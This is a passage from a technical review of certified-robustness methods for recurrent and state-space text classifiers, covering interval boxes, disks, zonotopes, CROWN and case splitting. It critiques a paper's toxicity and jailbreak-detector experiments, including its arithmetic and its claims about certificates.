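A bounded half-width does not guarantee a certificate, because the margin must exceed the half-width. For the triangular matrix above, the first half-width approaches $4.4\,\delta$, so with $C = (1, 0)$, $D = 0$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the half-width of the score approaches 0.44. If the score is 0.3 at every length, the method certifies inputs of up to three words and abstains on longer ones, since the half-width is 0.295 at three words and exceeds 0.3 after that.

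An unbounded width does not rule out certificates either. Suppose the state is a single number, $A = 1.1$, $B = C = 1$, $D = 0$, and every input is 1. The score and the half-width both grow exponentially with the length of the input, but the half-width is always $\delta$ times the score. The method therefore certifies the input at every length for any radius $\delta$ below 1.

If the norm is slightly below 1, the limit is finite but may be too large to be useful. The table shows the half-width for a single state coordinate with $A = a$, $B = C = 1$ and $D = 0$, a case in which the box is exact.

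| $a$ | After 64 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.0\,\delta$ | $2\,\delta$ |
| 0.9 | $10.0\,\delta$ | $10\,\delta$ |
| 0.99 | $47.4\,\delta$ | $100\,\delta$ |
| 0.999 | $62.0\,\delta$ | $1{,}000\,\delta$ |
| 1 | $64.0\,\delta$ | None |
| 1.01 | $89.0\,\delta$ | None |

At $a = 0.999$ the half-width needs about 2,300 steps to reach 90% of its limit, so the limit is a poor guide to the width for a 64-word comment. Raising $a$ to 1 makes the half-width grow without bound as the sequence lengthens, but at 64 steps it changes the width by only about 3%.

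### The hinge penalty

Training normally adjusts the matrices to reduce a classification loss, which is large when the model gives high confidence to wrong labels. Thapliyal adds a penalty on the norm:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda\,\max(0,\ \|A\|_\infty - 1).$$

The penalty is a hinge function of the norm, which is zero up to 1 and then rises linearly, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets its strength. When the norm is below 1, the penalty's gradient is zero, so only the classification loss affects training. When the norm is above 1, the penalty pulls every nonzero entry in the row with the largest absolute sum towards 0 at the same rate.

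For the triangular matrix with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.01, the penalty would subtract 0.001 from both entries of the first row at each step of plain gradient descent. If the classification loss did not oppose this change, 50 steps would turn $(0.5, 0.6)$ into $(0.45, 0.55)$, and the penalty would stop there. The classification loss usually does oppose it, so the norm can end up above 1 if $\lambda$ is too small. The certificates remain valid in that case because the boxes are computed from the trained matrices, whatever their norm.

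Thapliyal prefers the penalty to a hard limit because it works with any standard optimiser and lets the norm exceed 1 for a while during training. The penalty also pushes in a sensible direction, because reducing the absolute value of any entry of $A$, with everything else fixed, never widens a box. It can widen the exact range, though, by removing a cancellation. For example, the matrix $0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ has spectral radius 0, since its square is zero, but replacing its lower-left entry with 0 raises the spectral radius to 0.6.

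The penalty also stops once the norm falls to 1, so it does not push the norm lower. Thapliyal's penalised classifier finished with a norm of 0.999. A developer who wants the bound to stay below $20\,\delta\|B\|_\infty$ would have to penalise any excess over 0.95 instead. Training can also satisfy the penalty by changing the units of the state, as in the triangular example, but this makes no input more robust. The penalty does not act on $B$, $C$, $D$ or the margins, and Thapliyal acknowledges that the margins depend on the training objective and the data.

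For matrices that rotate the state, the penalty is stricter than robustness requires. To reduce the norm of the rotating matrix to 1 while keeping the 45-degree turn, training has to lower the factor from 0.6 to 0.5, which lowers $\rho(A)$ from 0.85 to 0.71. The magnitude of an input's effect on the state then halves every 2 steps instead of every 4.2. The exact range was already bounded, so the model's memory is shortened only because boxes enclose rotated sets loosely. Penalising the exact half-width instead would avoid this.

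### What fast forgetting can cost

The steps that shrink old perturbations also shrink old information. With a norm of 0.9, the largest change that the first of 64 words can make to any state coordinate shrinks to at most 0.13% of its original size by the last word. This matters if the correct classification depends on the first word, but it may not matter if the comment ends in an insult.

Suppose the single-coordinate classifier receives 64 inputs, where the first is 1 or −1 and decides the label, and the other 63 are 0. The margin is $a^{63}$, and dividing it by the half-width for $\delta = 1$ gives the largest certified radius. The radius is about 0.00013 at $a = 0.9$, 0.011 at 0.99, and 0.016 at 1. It is 0.021 at $a = 1.01$, which violates the norm condition. Slower forgetting gives a larger radius on this task because lowering $a$ shrinks the margin faster than the interval. If the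 last input decided the label instead, the margin would always be 1 and a smaller $a$ would give a larger radius. A developer needs to know which part of the sequence decides the label before choosing how strongly to penalise the norm.

Real text is an easier case than this example when the evidence recurs. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) derives a limit on the memory that a uniformly contracting recurrence can generate by itself when its inputs are uncorrelated noise. The limit does not apply to correlated inputs, because the recurrence can inherit long memory from them. For example, a hostile theme that runs through a whole comment is still present in its last words. The limit also does not cover models that contract only on average, which matters for selective models because their decay depends on the input.

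Xie and Alanwar capped the *time constant* of each state coordinate in small trained selective and gated models and measured the effect on memory. The time constant is roughly the number of tokens (words, in these models) over which a coordinate's contents fade to 37%. Models with a cap of 512 tokens, trained for robustness over repeated contexts, retained no detectable evidence of a document after 4,096 tokens of neutral text. Over that distance, a coordinate at the cap keeps only about 0.03% of its contents. On a separate task that required memory, only one setting, a cap of 2,048 tokens (twice the span the task required), kept the certificates and stayed within 5 percentage points of the memory performance of ordinary interval training.

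## Experiments on a trained linear classifier

To test the norm penalty, Thapliyal trained the small toxicity classifier once with it and once without it, and counted how many comments the boxes certified. The boxes certified more comments at every radius when the classifier was trained with the penalty. It is less clear why they still fail to certify so many comments, because Thapliyal did not compare their width with the exact output range in this experiment.

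### Data and training

The comments come from a collection that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues built from online forums for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). A comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. Crowd workers rated all 1,804,875 comments, and 8.00% were rated toxic.

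Thapliyal trained two classifiers on 10,000 of these comments, one with a penalty strength of $\lambda = 0.1$ and one with $\lambda = 0$, and used 600 other comments for certification. Both classifiers represent each word with 32 numbers, have 8 state coordinates and read at most 64 words. After training, the row-sum norm $\|A\|_\infty$ was 0.999 with the penalty and 1.091 without it. Toxic comments are rare, so the training loss gave them extra weight. Thapliyal built the classifiers to check the theory, not to compete with real toxicity filters.

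### Certified fractions

Each percentage below is a share of the comments that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Radius | Penalised: toxic | Penalised: non-toxic | Penalised: all | Unpenalised: toxic | Unpenalised: non-toxic | Unpenalised: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 58.8% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 24.2% | 43.1% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 44.1% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 9.1% | 33.7% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 23.5% | 38.4% | 36.9% | 6.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
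| 0.001 | 11.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 5.9% | 13.5% | 12.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The boxes still certify 41.0% for the unpenalised classifier at the smallest radius, so a norm above 1 does not prevent certification, although Thapliyal writes in the abstract that such a norm makes it impossible at any practical radius. At a radius of 0.001, the boxes certify about a quarter of the comments that the penalised classifier labels correctly, but almost none for the unpenalised one.

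Thapliyal repeated the penalised training with three random seeds and gives the spread at radius 0.0001 as "±0.24", without a unit. If this means 0.24 percentage points, the spread is smaller than the effect of a single comment. If it is a fraction, the spread is 24 points, more than the 18-point gap between the two classifiers at that radius. Thapliyal calls the variation moderate and attributes it partly to the small number of toxic comments, which fits the second reading better. The penalised classifier's advantage at 0.0001 could then depend on the seed. At 0.001 the spread would be 16 points around the penalised classifier's 25.7%, compared with 0.3% for the unpenalised one.

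### How many comments stand behind the percentages

The number of correctly labelled comments can be inferred from the percentages. For the penalised classifier, all five toxic percentages fit a total of 34 toxic comments, of which the boxes certify 20, 15, 8, 4 and 2 as the radius grows. No smaller total fits, and the next that does, 68, would require more than 600 toxic and non-toxic comments combined to produce the overall column. The non-toxic percentages fit 297 comments. The same reasoning gives 33 toxic and 267 non-toxic comments for the unpenalised classifier. These counts reproduce every overall percentage to the printed decimal, which suggests that the column comes from a single run, although it is labelled as an average over three seeds.

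Each toxic comment therefore accounts for about 3 percentage points. The 11.8% at radius 0.001 is 4 comments out of 34, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 27%. The upper end nearly reaches the 27.3% for non-toxic comments, so the gap between the classes at this radius is uncertain. Thapliyal attributes the lower figures for toxic comments to their extra weight in the loss, which compresses their scores.

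If the counts are right, the penalised classifier labelled 331 of the 600 comments correctly, or 55%, and the unpenalised one labelled 300, or 50%. In a sample with the same share of toxic comments as the full collection, a program that labelled every comment harmless would be right 92% of the time. The extra weight on toxic comments probably explains much of the gap, since it makes false alarms more likely.

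Certified accuracy, which counts misclassified comments as failures, is correspondingly low. At radius 0.0001 it is 196 out of 600 (33%) with the penalty and 123 out of 600 (21%) without it. At radius 0.001 it is 14% with the penalty and 0.2% without it. The penalty still helps when all 600 comments are counted, but most of them have no certificate of a correct label at any radius in the table.

### Small margins or wide boxes

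The boxes certify a correctly labelled comment when its margin exceeds the half-width of its final interval. Thapliyal reports a mean score of 0.14 for correctly labelled toxic comments. At radius 0.001, the half-width under the penalised classifier is between 0.11 and 0.18 for most comments. Within one trained linear classifier, the half-width depends only on the number of words, so this range reflects differences in comment length.

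The mean overstates the typical margin. Half-widths are proportional to the radius, so at 0.0002 they are between about 0.022 and 0.036. Nineteen of the inferred 34 toxic comments have no certificate at that radius, so if the range applies to them too, more than half of the toxic comments have margins of at most 0.036. A few confident scores must then raise the mean to 0.14. By the same calculation, the two comments still certified at 0.002 would need scores averaging more than 1.

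Thapliyal concludes that small margins, not loose bounds, limit the number of certificates. This conclusion relies on the false claim that boxes are exact for every linear model. If the exact half-width is much smaller than the propagated one, many of the comments on which the method abstains are robust, and the loose boxes are what limit the number of certificates.

The published table shows how much certification could depend on tightness, the exact half-width divided by the propagated one. Suppose tightness has the same value $\tau$ at every length. The exact half-width at radius $\delta$ then equals the propagated half-width at radius $\tau\delta$, so the exact method certifies at $\delta$ the same comments that the boxes certify at $\tau\delta$. The rows for smaller radii therefore show what the exact method would certify at a radius of 0.001 for different values of $\tau$.

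| Assumed tightness $\tau$ | Penalised: certified at 0.001 by the exact range | Unpenalised: certified at 0.001 by the exact range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (boxes exact) | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.2 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.1 | 59.2% | 41.0% |

Nobody knows which row applies to the trained classifiers. Mao and colleagues' formula for random weights gives a ratio of 0.43 for one word and eight state coordinates, which would put the penalised figure between 36.9% and 48.6%. Training and longer comments can raise or lower the ratio.

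Computing the exact half-widths from the trained weights would show which abstentions are due to loose boxes and which are due to small margins. If a comment's margin exceeds its exact half-width, the comment is robust and the boxes were too loose to prove it. Otherwise, moving every input coordinate in its most damaging direction takes the score to 0 or beyond, so the abstention is due to the small margin.

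The same calculation would show whether the penalty makes the classifier less sensitive to perturbations or only makes a classifier of similar sensitivity easier to enclose in boxes. A norm of 1.091 is compatible with either, since a matrix with that norm can still have a spectral radius below 1. In the table above, the penalised classifier's lead at radius 0.001 falls from a factor of about 80 to 1.4 if both classifiers have a tightness of 0.1.

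Thapliyal recommends better features, more data or a loss that rewards larger margins. Training has to increase the margin relative to the half-width. Multiplying $C$ and $D$ by 10 would raise the mean toxic score from 0.14 to 1.4, but it would also multiply every half-width by 10 and leave the certificates unchanged.

### Comment length

Thapliyal also varied the maximum length $T$ at a radius of 0.0001 in two experiments, which gave conflicting results for the unpenalised classifier. In the first, its certified fraction falls to zero by 32 words. In the second, it falls from 99.2% at 4 words to 42.1% at 64 and then levels off. The main results table lists 41.0% for the same radius at 64 words, which is close to the second result and incompatible with the first.

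The penalised classifier's figures vary too. The paper describes its certified fraction as nearly flat from 8 to 64 words in the first experiment, but reports a fall from 99.6% at 4 words to 62.9% at 64 in the second. The main table gives 59.2%, and a passage on the jailbreak detector gives 68% for what appears to be the same comparison. Different seeds or checkpoints could explain differences of a few points, but could not plausibly explain a fall to zero when the other two results are above 40%.

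In the second experiment, both classifiers level off beyond 64 words. For the penalised one, Thapliyal attributes this to the box reaching its steady-state width, but the norm bound does not support that explanation. In units of $\delta\|B\|_\infty$, the bound on the state's half-width at a norm of 0.999 is 62 after 64 steps and 120 after 128 steps, and its limit is 1,000. At 64 steps it is therefore only about 6% of its limit and still growing. The limit is also very sensitive to the third decimal of the norm. The paper's appendix gives the norm as 0.998 in one place, which would halve the limit to 500 but change the value at 64 steps only from 62 to 60.

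The actual box may still have settled by then, because the norm bound can be far too pessimistic. If the spectral radius of $|A|$ were 0.9, the remaining growth after 64 steps would usually be negligible. Checking this requires the eigenvalues of $|A|$ or the computed half-widths. A simpler possibility is that the extra steps contain no words, since the classifier reads at most 64. That would explain why the unpenalised classifier levels off at the same point even though its norm bound keeps growing exponentially.

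Thapliyal also says that the measured interval widths match the steady-state bound when the norm is near 1. After 64 steps at a norm of 0.999, the largest half-width of the state box is at most 6.2% of that bound, so the widths should not match it there.

The paper's comparison of how much the classifiers amplify a perturbation contains an arithmetic error. It gives $1.091^{64} \times 10^{-4}$ as about 0.104, but $1.091^{64}$ is about 264, so the product is about 0.026. The corresponding value for the penalised classifier, about 0.000094, is correct. The ratio is therefore about 280, between two and three orders of magnitude rather than the four Thapliyal states.

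Even the corrected ratio covers only a perturbation to the state that passes through 64 further steps. Summing the contributions of all 64 words gives a norm bound of about 2,885 times $\delta\|B\|_\infty$ for the unpenalised classifier and 62 times for the penalised one. If the norms of $B$ are similar, the first bound is about 47 times the second. The certificates suggest a much smaller difference. The unpenalised classifier certifies 41.0% at radius 0.0001, and the penalised classifier's share falls to that level between 0.0002 and 0.0005. At that point in the table, the unpenalised classifier's half-widths, relative to its margins, are roughly two to five times as large as the penalised classifier's.

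### The jailbreak detector has no such certificate

The larger detector in the same paper flags jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful output from a language model. It has two recurrent layers and uses embeddings from Mamba-130M, a small pretrained language model. Thapliyal presents formal certification as this detector's main advantage over simpler ones, but the certificates in the experiment are for the small toxicity classifier. Thapliyal restricts the box results to that linear model in the list of limitations. The appendix adds that the analysis does not carry over directly to the nonlinear detector, and extending the boxes to nonlinear state-space models is listed as future work. Xie and Alanwar likewise describe the result as covering a linear time-invariant classifier at a finite length.

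The simpler detectors detected harmful prompts at least as well as the recurrent detector. One was a *linear probe*, which averages the embeddings of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt and computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the average. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, the probe caught all 520 and the recurrent detector caught 517. On the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, the probe caught 398 and the recurrent detector caught 395. The probe also ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one on three benchmarks, to the precision reported.

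Thapliyal still prefers the recurrent detector because, according to the paper, neither the probe nor a small neural network on the same averages can provide a robustness guarantee at any radius. However, two lines of algebra are enough to derive a guarantee for the probe.

### A certificate for the linear probe

Let $u_1, \dots, u_T$ be the token embeddings, $w$ the probe's weights and $b$ a constant. The score is

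$$s = w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t + b.$$

If every coordinate of every embedding moves by at most $\delta$, every coordinate of the average also moves by at most $\delta$. The score therefore changes by at most

$$|s' - s| \le \delta\sum_j |w_j| = \delta\|w\|_1.$$

Shifting every token by $\delta$ in the direction of the weights' signs, or in the opposite direction, reaches this limit, so the exact output range is $[s - \delta\|w\|_1,\ s + \delta\|w\|_1]$. The label is certified whenever the classification is correct and $|s| > \delta\|w\|_1$. Thapliyal trained the probe with logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability with an increasing function, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the score.

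For example, if $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, then $\|w\|_1 = 3.5$. A correctly classified prompt with a score of 0.7 keeps its label at every radius below $0.7/3.5 = 0.2$. The score interval does not widen with the length of the prompt, unlike the intervals in most recurrent classifiers. If only one token can change, the largest change in the score falls to $\delta\|w\|_1/T$.

The probe can also be written as a linear recurrent classifier for prompts of length $T$. The state adds $u_t/T$ at each step, so $A$ is the identity matrix, and the readout is $w$ with the boundary shifted by $b$. The row-sum norm of $A$ is 1, which violates Thapliyal's contraction condition. Box propagation still gives the exact range of the score, because each input coordinate affects the score through only one state coordinate.

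Five months before Thapliyal's paper, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, published a more general formula for a linear classification head. If coordinate $i$ of the head's input lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest score is

$$\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i) + b.$$

For a box that extends $\delta$ in each direction from the average embedding, this equals $s - \delta\|w\|_1$. Kezins and colleagues applied the formula to toxicity classifiers built on three language models (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B). They drew boxes around the internal representations of known toxic text and tested whether the head would flag every point inside. Every box they tried contained points that the head would not flag. Some of these points may correspond to no actual text, but the calculation is exact, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates.

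The claim about small neural networks is also too strong. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applies interval bounds to a movie-review classifier that averages word vectors and feeds the result through a two-layer network. Such bounds are sound but usually not exact, because the network is nonlinear.

The certified radii for Thapliyal's probe would take almost no work to compute. The absolute values of its 768 weights sum to $\|w\|_1$, and dividing a correctly classified prompt's margin by this sum gives the exact radius below which no perturbation changes the prompt's label.

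## Experiments on gated, selective and multi-layer recurrent models

In a selective or gated model, the input determines how much of the old state is kept, so the exact formula for linear classifiers does not apply. Interval propagation still gives sound bounds, but their usefulness varies widely with the kind of recurrence.

### When the decay depends on the input

Xie and Alanwar studied layers in which each state coordinate, or *channel*, has its own recurrence:

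$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1.$$

The *decay* $a_t$ is the fraction of the old state that remains after the step, and the *injection* $u_t$ is what the current input adds. In their S4D-type layer, named after an earlier state-space model, the decay is fixed after training. Mamba computes a positive *timescale* $\Delta_t$ from the layer's recent inputs and sets $a_t = e^{-\alpha\Delta_t}$, where $\alpha$ is a trained positive number, so a larger timescale erases more of the state. The minGRU-type layer, a simplified gated network, computes a number $z_t$ between 0 and 1 and a candidate value $g_t$, then sets $a_t = 1 - z_t$ and $u_t = z_t g_t$. In all three layers, the decay does not depend on the old state.

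The interval calculation first bounds the coefficients. Suppose the decay has centre $a_c$, half-width $a_r$ and upper end $a_{hi}$, the injection has centre $u_c$ and half-width $u_r$, and the old state has centre $c$ and half-width $r$. The centre of the new state is then $c' = u_c + a_c c$, and its half-width is

$$r' = u_r + a_r|c| + a_{hi}\,r.$$

This is sound because the distance of any possible new state from $c'$ splits into three parts:

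$$ah + u - c' = a(h - c) + (a - a_c)c + (u - u_c).$$

The absolute values of these parts are at most $a_{hi}r$, $a_r|c|$ and $u_r$. The second part is absent when the decay is fixed.

For example, let the decay lie in $[0.7, 0.9]$, the old state in $[1.9, 2.1]$ and the injection in $[0.95, 1.05]$. The new centre is $0.8 \times 2 + 1 = 2.6$, and the new half-width is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.05 = 0.34$. With a fixed decay of 0.8, the half-width would be only 0.13.

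Multiplying the intervals endpoint by endpoint gives a slightly tighter result, $[2.28, 2.94]$ instead of $[2.26, 2.94]$. The half-widths differ by $a_r\min(r, |c|)$, which is negligible for very narrow intervals but can matter for wide ones. If the same decay and injection intervals recur at every step, the centre form converges to $[-0.5, 10.5]$ and the endpoint form to about $[3.17, 10.5]$, so only the endpoint form shows that the state stays positive.

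### Loss within a step and loss across steps

Even the endpoint form loses precision within a step, because it treats the decay and the injection as independent although both come from the same input. If a minGRU-type channel has an old state and a candidate value of exactly 1, and $z$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the new state is $(1 - z) + z = 1$ whatever $z$ is. The interval calculation instead adds $[0.7, 0.9]$ to $[0.1, 0.3]$ and returns $[0.8, 1.2]$.

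Xie and Alanwar distinguish this loss from the loss across steps, called the wrapping effect, which can compound with every further word. Wrapping does not occur in the three layers above, because each channel's set of possible states is an interval, and the endpoint form computes exactly the states that the decay and injection intervals allow. Given the coefficient intervals, boxes are therefore exact in time for these layers, in the sense introduced earlier.

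All the looseness in such a layer therefore comes from computing the coefficient intervals, but this looseness can still be large. Before the input reaches the recurrence, it passes through normalisation, a convolution over four neighbouring words and nonlinear functions, and interval arithmetic loses precision in these steps. A second layer receives boxes from the first and also loses the relations between their values at different positions, so the theory does not rule out looseness that grows with sequence length in a deep model.

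### Looseness at different lengths

To measure it, Xie and Alanwar compare the interval bound with the model's sensitivity to very small perturbations. Let $m$ be the predicted label's score minus the other label's score, and let $b(\delta)$ be the interval method's lower bound on $m$ at radius $\delta$. The bound falls by $W(\delta) = b(0) - b(\delta)$. Let $D$ be the sum of the absolute derivatives of $m$ with respect to all perturbed input coordinates, so that a small perturbation can lower $m$ by about $\delta D$ at most. The *looseness* is

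$$R = \frac{W(\delta)}{\delta D}.$$

A value of 1 means the bound falls only as fast as $m$ can. For the two-coordinate linear classifier worked by hand earlier, $R = 2.94/0.62 \approx 4.7$.

The models in the study have two layers, represent each word with 64 numbers and classify film reviews of up to 512 words as positive or negative. The researchers *pre-registered* the study by writing down the criteria for success before the main runs, and they report every failure. They varied the input length by placing up to 4,096 words of neutral licence text before each of 200 reviews. Every embedding coordinate, in both the licence text and the review, could move by up to $10^{-8}$. This radius is too small to represent a realistic attack, but it shows how boxes spread through the model.

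| Layer (three trained models each) | Looseness $R$ | $R$ at 4,096 words divided by $R$ at 256 | Reviews certified after 4,096 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D-type | 508–906 | 0.83–1.06 | 91–92.5% |
| minGRU-type | 20,700–29,900 | 0.93–0.98 | 89.5–90.5% |
| Mamba | 29,500–178,000 | 0.69–0.97 | 86.5–93.5% |

The looseness barely changed between 256 and 4,096 words, although the prediction allowed it to grow tenfold. Another Mamba model, which reads individual bytes, behaved the same way but missed one of the original criteria, which concerned how closely the width follows the radius. The theory permits this flat profile but does not predict it, so the profile may not hold for larger models.

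The bounds are still very loose. An $R$ of $100{,}000$ means that the bound reduces the margin about 100,000 times as fast as a small perturbation can. The bounds for the selective layers also get much worse as the radius grows. When the radius rises from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$, the median loss of margin per unit of radius on the review alone increases by a factor of about 6 million for Mamba and 9,000 for the minGRU-type layer. It hardly changes for the S4D-type layer.

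Training on interval bounds removes most of this looseness. Models Xie and Alanwar trained this way had $R$ between 1.65 and 2.01 at every finite length they tested, but most classified unperturbed reviews less accurately.

### Disks for states that rotate

Some state-space models store pairs of real numbers and rotate and shrink each pair at every step. Each pair represents a complex number, which the step multiplies by a fixed complex number $\lambda$ with absolute value below 1. If $\lambda$ rotates by an angle $\theta$, each step scales a box around the pair by the factor $|\lambda|(|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|)$. In two trained models of this kind, this factor was at least 1 for 86–87% of the pairs and reached about 1.39, although every pair actually shrinks.

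A disk avoids the problem because rotating a disk leaves its shape unchanged. It keeps one relation that a box loses, namely that the two numbers cannot both be at their extremes at once. If an input with half-width $x_r$ enters through the complex coefficient $b$, the disk's radius follows

$$\rho_t = |\lambda|\rho_{t-1} + |b|x_r.$$

The disk overestimates the reachable set because each real input moves the state along a line segment, and the disk does not account for the segment's direction. However long the sequence, the disk's radius is at most $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times the distance from the centre to the farthest reachable state. To see this, let $S$ be the disk's radius, which is the sum of the segments' half-lengths. A segment's reach in a given direction is its half-length times the absolute cosine of the angle between them. The absolute cosine averages $2/\pi$ over all directions,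 so the segments' combined reach averages $2S/\pi$ and must be at least that in some direction.

Xie and Alanwar ran both methods on the same weights and reviews. With boxes, the looseness was about $4.8 \times 10^{65}$ on the review alone. After 1,024 words of neutral text, the bounds exceeded the largest number the program could store on 98–99% of the reviews. With disks, the looseness stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length. At radius $10^{-8}$, the disk method certified 84.5% of the reviews for one model and 93.5% for the other after 4,096 words.

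Disks work well here because the rotation is the same at every step. If the angle depends on the input, uncertainty about the angle spreads the state along an arc, and the disk can be arbitrarily many times larger than the smallest one that fits. It is not yet known which shape would suit such a model.

### Why boxes fail in gated cells

The older *long short-term memory* (LSTM) and *gated recurrent unit* (GRU) designs compute their gates from both the previous state and the current input, so each state coordinate can affect how every other coordinate changes. A perturbation's effects through different coordinates may partly cancel, but the interval calculation adds their magnitudes.

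Xie and Alanwar found that, on the median review, the effect of a very small change shrank from word to word, while the width of the interval grew at a rate of 0.16 to 0.84 per word on a natural logarithmic scale. At a rate of 0.78, which they found in the first layer of one GRU, the width more than doubles with each word. A half-width of $10^{-10}$ would then reach 1 after about 30 words, and the measured box reached half its maximum size after 28. Growth stops only because the state values cannot leave the range from −1 to 1, and by then the box contains almost no information.

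To test the effect on certificates, they also perturbed a single word and found the largest radius that boxes could certify. Moving the word back by 16 positions or fewer cut the median certified radius to at most 0.012% of its value for the word next to the readout. From 128 positions onward, the boxes certified nothing. By contrast, the median certified radius grew by a factor of 9.7–18 in Mamba and 24–58 in the S4D-type layer as the distance increased from 1 to 1,024, because a distant word has less influence on the score.

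The researchers originally predicted that looseness in gated models would grow at least tenfold between 256 and 4,096 words. This prediction failed because the boxes had already reached their maximum size within the review. A trial run on a few reviews had shown this, so the researchers added a criterion to fit it, and they do not count meeting that criterion as a confirmed prediction.

A constructed example shows that the interval boxes cause this failure, since it occurs even when the network is stable. In an LSTM with two hidden units and constant gates, the true perturbations contract and the reachable set shrinks in proportion to the radius. Yet for every positive radius, the interval box approaches a width of at least 0.94.

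### Zonotopes and linear relaxation

Tighter methods track how uncertain quantities are related. The zonotopes introduced earlier do this with shared symbols. After the first step of the two-coordinate example at $\delta = 0.1$, the state is $(1 + 0.1e,\ 0.5 + 0.05e)$, where $e$ is any number from −1 to 1. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives the exact range, $0.5 + 0.05e$, with a half-width of 0.05, whereas a box gives a half-width of 0.15.

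Nonlinear operations need approximation, and each approximation introduces new symbols. A program processing a long text therefore keeps a limited number of symbols and puts a box around the rest. With a limit of 2,048, zonotopes kept at least a tenth of the adjacent word's certified radius on most reviews up to a distance of 128 in the GRU and 512 in the LSTM. At distance 1,024 they still certified a positive radius on every review. Xie and Alanwar had predicted that 80% of reviews would keep a tenth of the radius at that distance. None did in the GRU, and between 14% and 58.5% did in the LSTM, depending on the trained model.

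Where boxes lose no precision between time steps, zonotopes mainly reduce the loss within each step. In one Mamba model, zonotopes with a budget of 256 gave a median certified radius 110 times that of boxes for the adjacent word and 30 times at distance 512. In the S4D-type model, the gain fell from a factor of 10 to 1.1, and on many reviews at distance 512 the zonotope certified a smaller radius than the box. Each zonotope bound at that distance took 34 to 110 times as long as a box calculation.

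*Linear relaxation* tracks how each hidden value depends on the original inputs. CROWN, the method mentioned earlier for digit classifiers, bounds each nonlinear function above and below with straight lines over the range of values the function can receive. It then works backwards from the score until the bounds on the score depend only on the inputs. If an input raises the score by one route and lowers it by another, the two effects cancel before the method takes the worst case. A purely linear model needs no approximating lines, so CROWN would return its exact output range.

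CROWN chooses its lines using bounds on the hidden values, which it computes with further backward passes. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, takes these bounds from interval propagation. On the gated models at distance 64, boxes and CROWN-IBP certified none of the 20 reviews tested per model. CROWN certified a radius at least a tenth of the adjacent word's on all of them, so the other two methods fail because they use intervals for the hidden values. Each CROWN bound took 160 to 181 seconds on four processor threads, far too slow for a filter that checks every message.

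CROWN-IBP's linear bounds do not always compensate for loose bounds on hidden values. On models trained with interval bounds, it certified 9–48% of reviews under word substitution, while ordinary interval propagation certified 38.5–59%. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to CROWN-IBP's intermediate boxes, which were wider than those in their own implementation.

### Splitting the problem into cases

POPQORN (2019) and Cert-RNN (2021) also propagated bounds through recurrent networks one step at a time. Lin and Hong start from POPQORN's linear bounds and add case splits where those bounds fail.

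The main difficulty is a hidden value whose sign is uncertain. Many networks apply ReLU, which returns 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the value lies between −0.04 and 0.09, the linear bounds enclose the function between two parallel lines with slope $0.09/0.13$, or about 0.69. The lines are about 0.028 apart, and later steps can amplify that gap. If the verifier treats negative and positive values as separate cases, ReLU is a straight line in each case and the gap disappears. For smooth functions such as tanh, splitting narrows the gap but does not remove it, and the best place to split is not always 0.

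Each split can double the number of cases, so five successive splits can create 32. Lin and Hong therefore choose which values to split by estimating how strongly each hidden value affects the correct label's score. They keep the five most influential values of uncertain sign and split the earliest first, because an early split also tightens the bounds at all later steps.

Their tests limited the Euclidean length of the change at each step instead of the change in each coordinate. For each of 50 samples per data set, they raised the permitted length in steps of 0.001 until the linear bounds failed, then tried splitting at that value. The table pools their results for networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden values. Each entry is the number of samples that splitting certified after the linear bounds had failed.

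| Data | Steps | ReLU networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs read in strips | 8 | 89 of 140 (64%) | 93 of 150 (62%) |
| Colour photographs read in strips | 32 | 47 of 150 (31%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Pen strokes of digits | 30 | 54 of 150 (36%) | 58 of 150 (39%) |
| Pen strokes of digits | 45 | 19 of 150 (13%) | 31 of 150 (21%) |

These percentages give the share of initially failed samples that splitting then certified, so they are not robust accuracies. A success may extend the certified radius by only 0.001. The percentages also fall as sequences get longer, because the same few splits remove a smaller share of the accumulated error. Small LSTMs show a similar decline, from 112 of 176 failed samples at two steps to 42 of 200 at seven.

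Splitting added more running time for tanh than for ReLU because the verifier has to fit new lines for tanh in each case. Most of the extra time goes into recomputing bounds for the cases. Ranking the hidden values takes longer for longer sequences, but the verifier does it only once per sample.

### A bound for Mamba cells at every length

The methods above start from a particular input. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, bound how far a perturbation can move a Mamba state for any input and any sequence length. They study one *cell*, a single state coordinate with the update

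$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)q_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t},$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and a target value $q_t$, which the model computes from the input.

Suppose two runs start from the same state between $-M$ and $M$. At every step their timescales differ by at most a factor of $e^\rho$, their targets differ by at most $\eta$, and the perturbed run's targets stay between $-M$ and $M$. The states of the two runs then never differ by more than

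$$E = \eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1).$$

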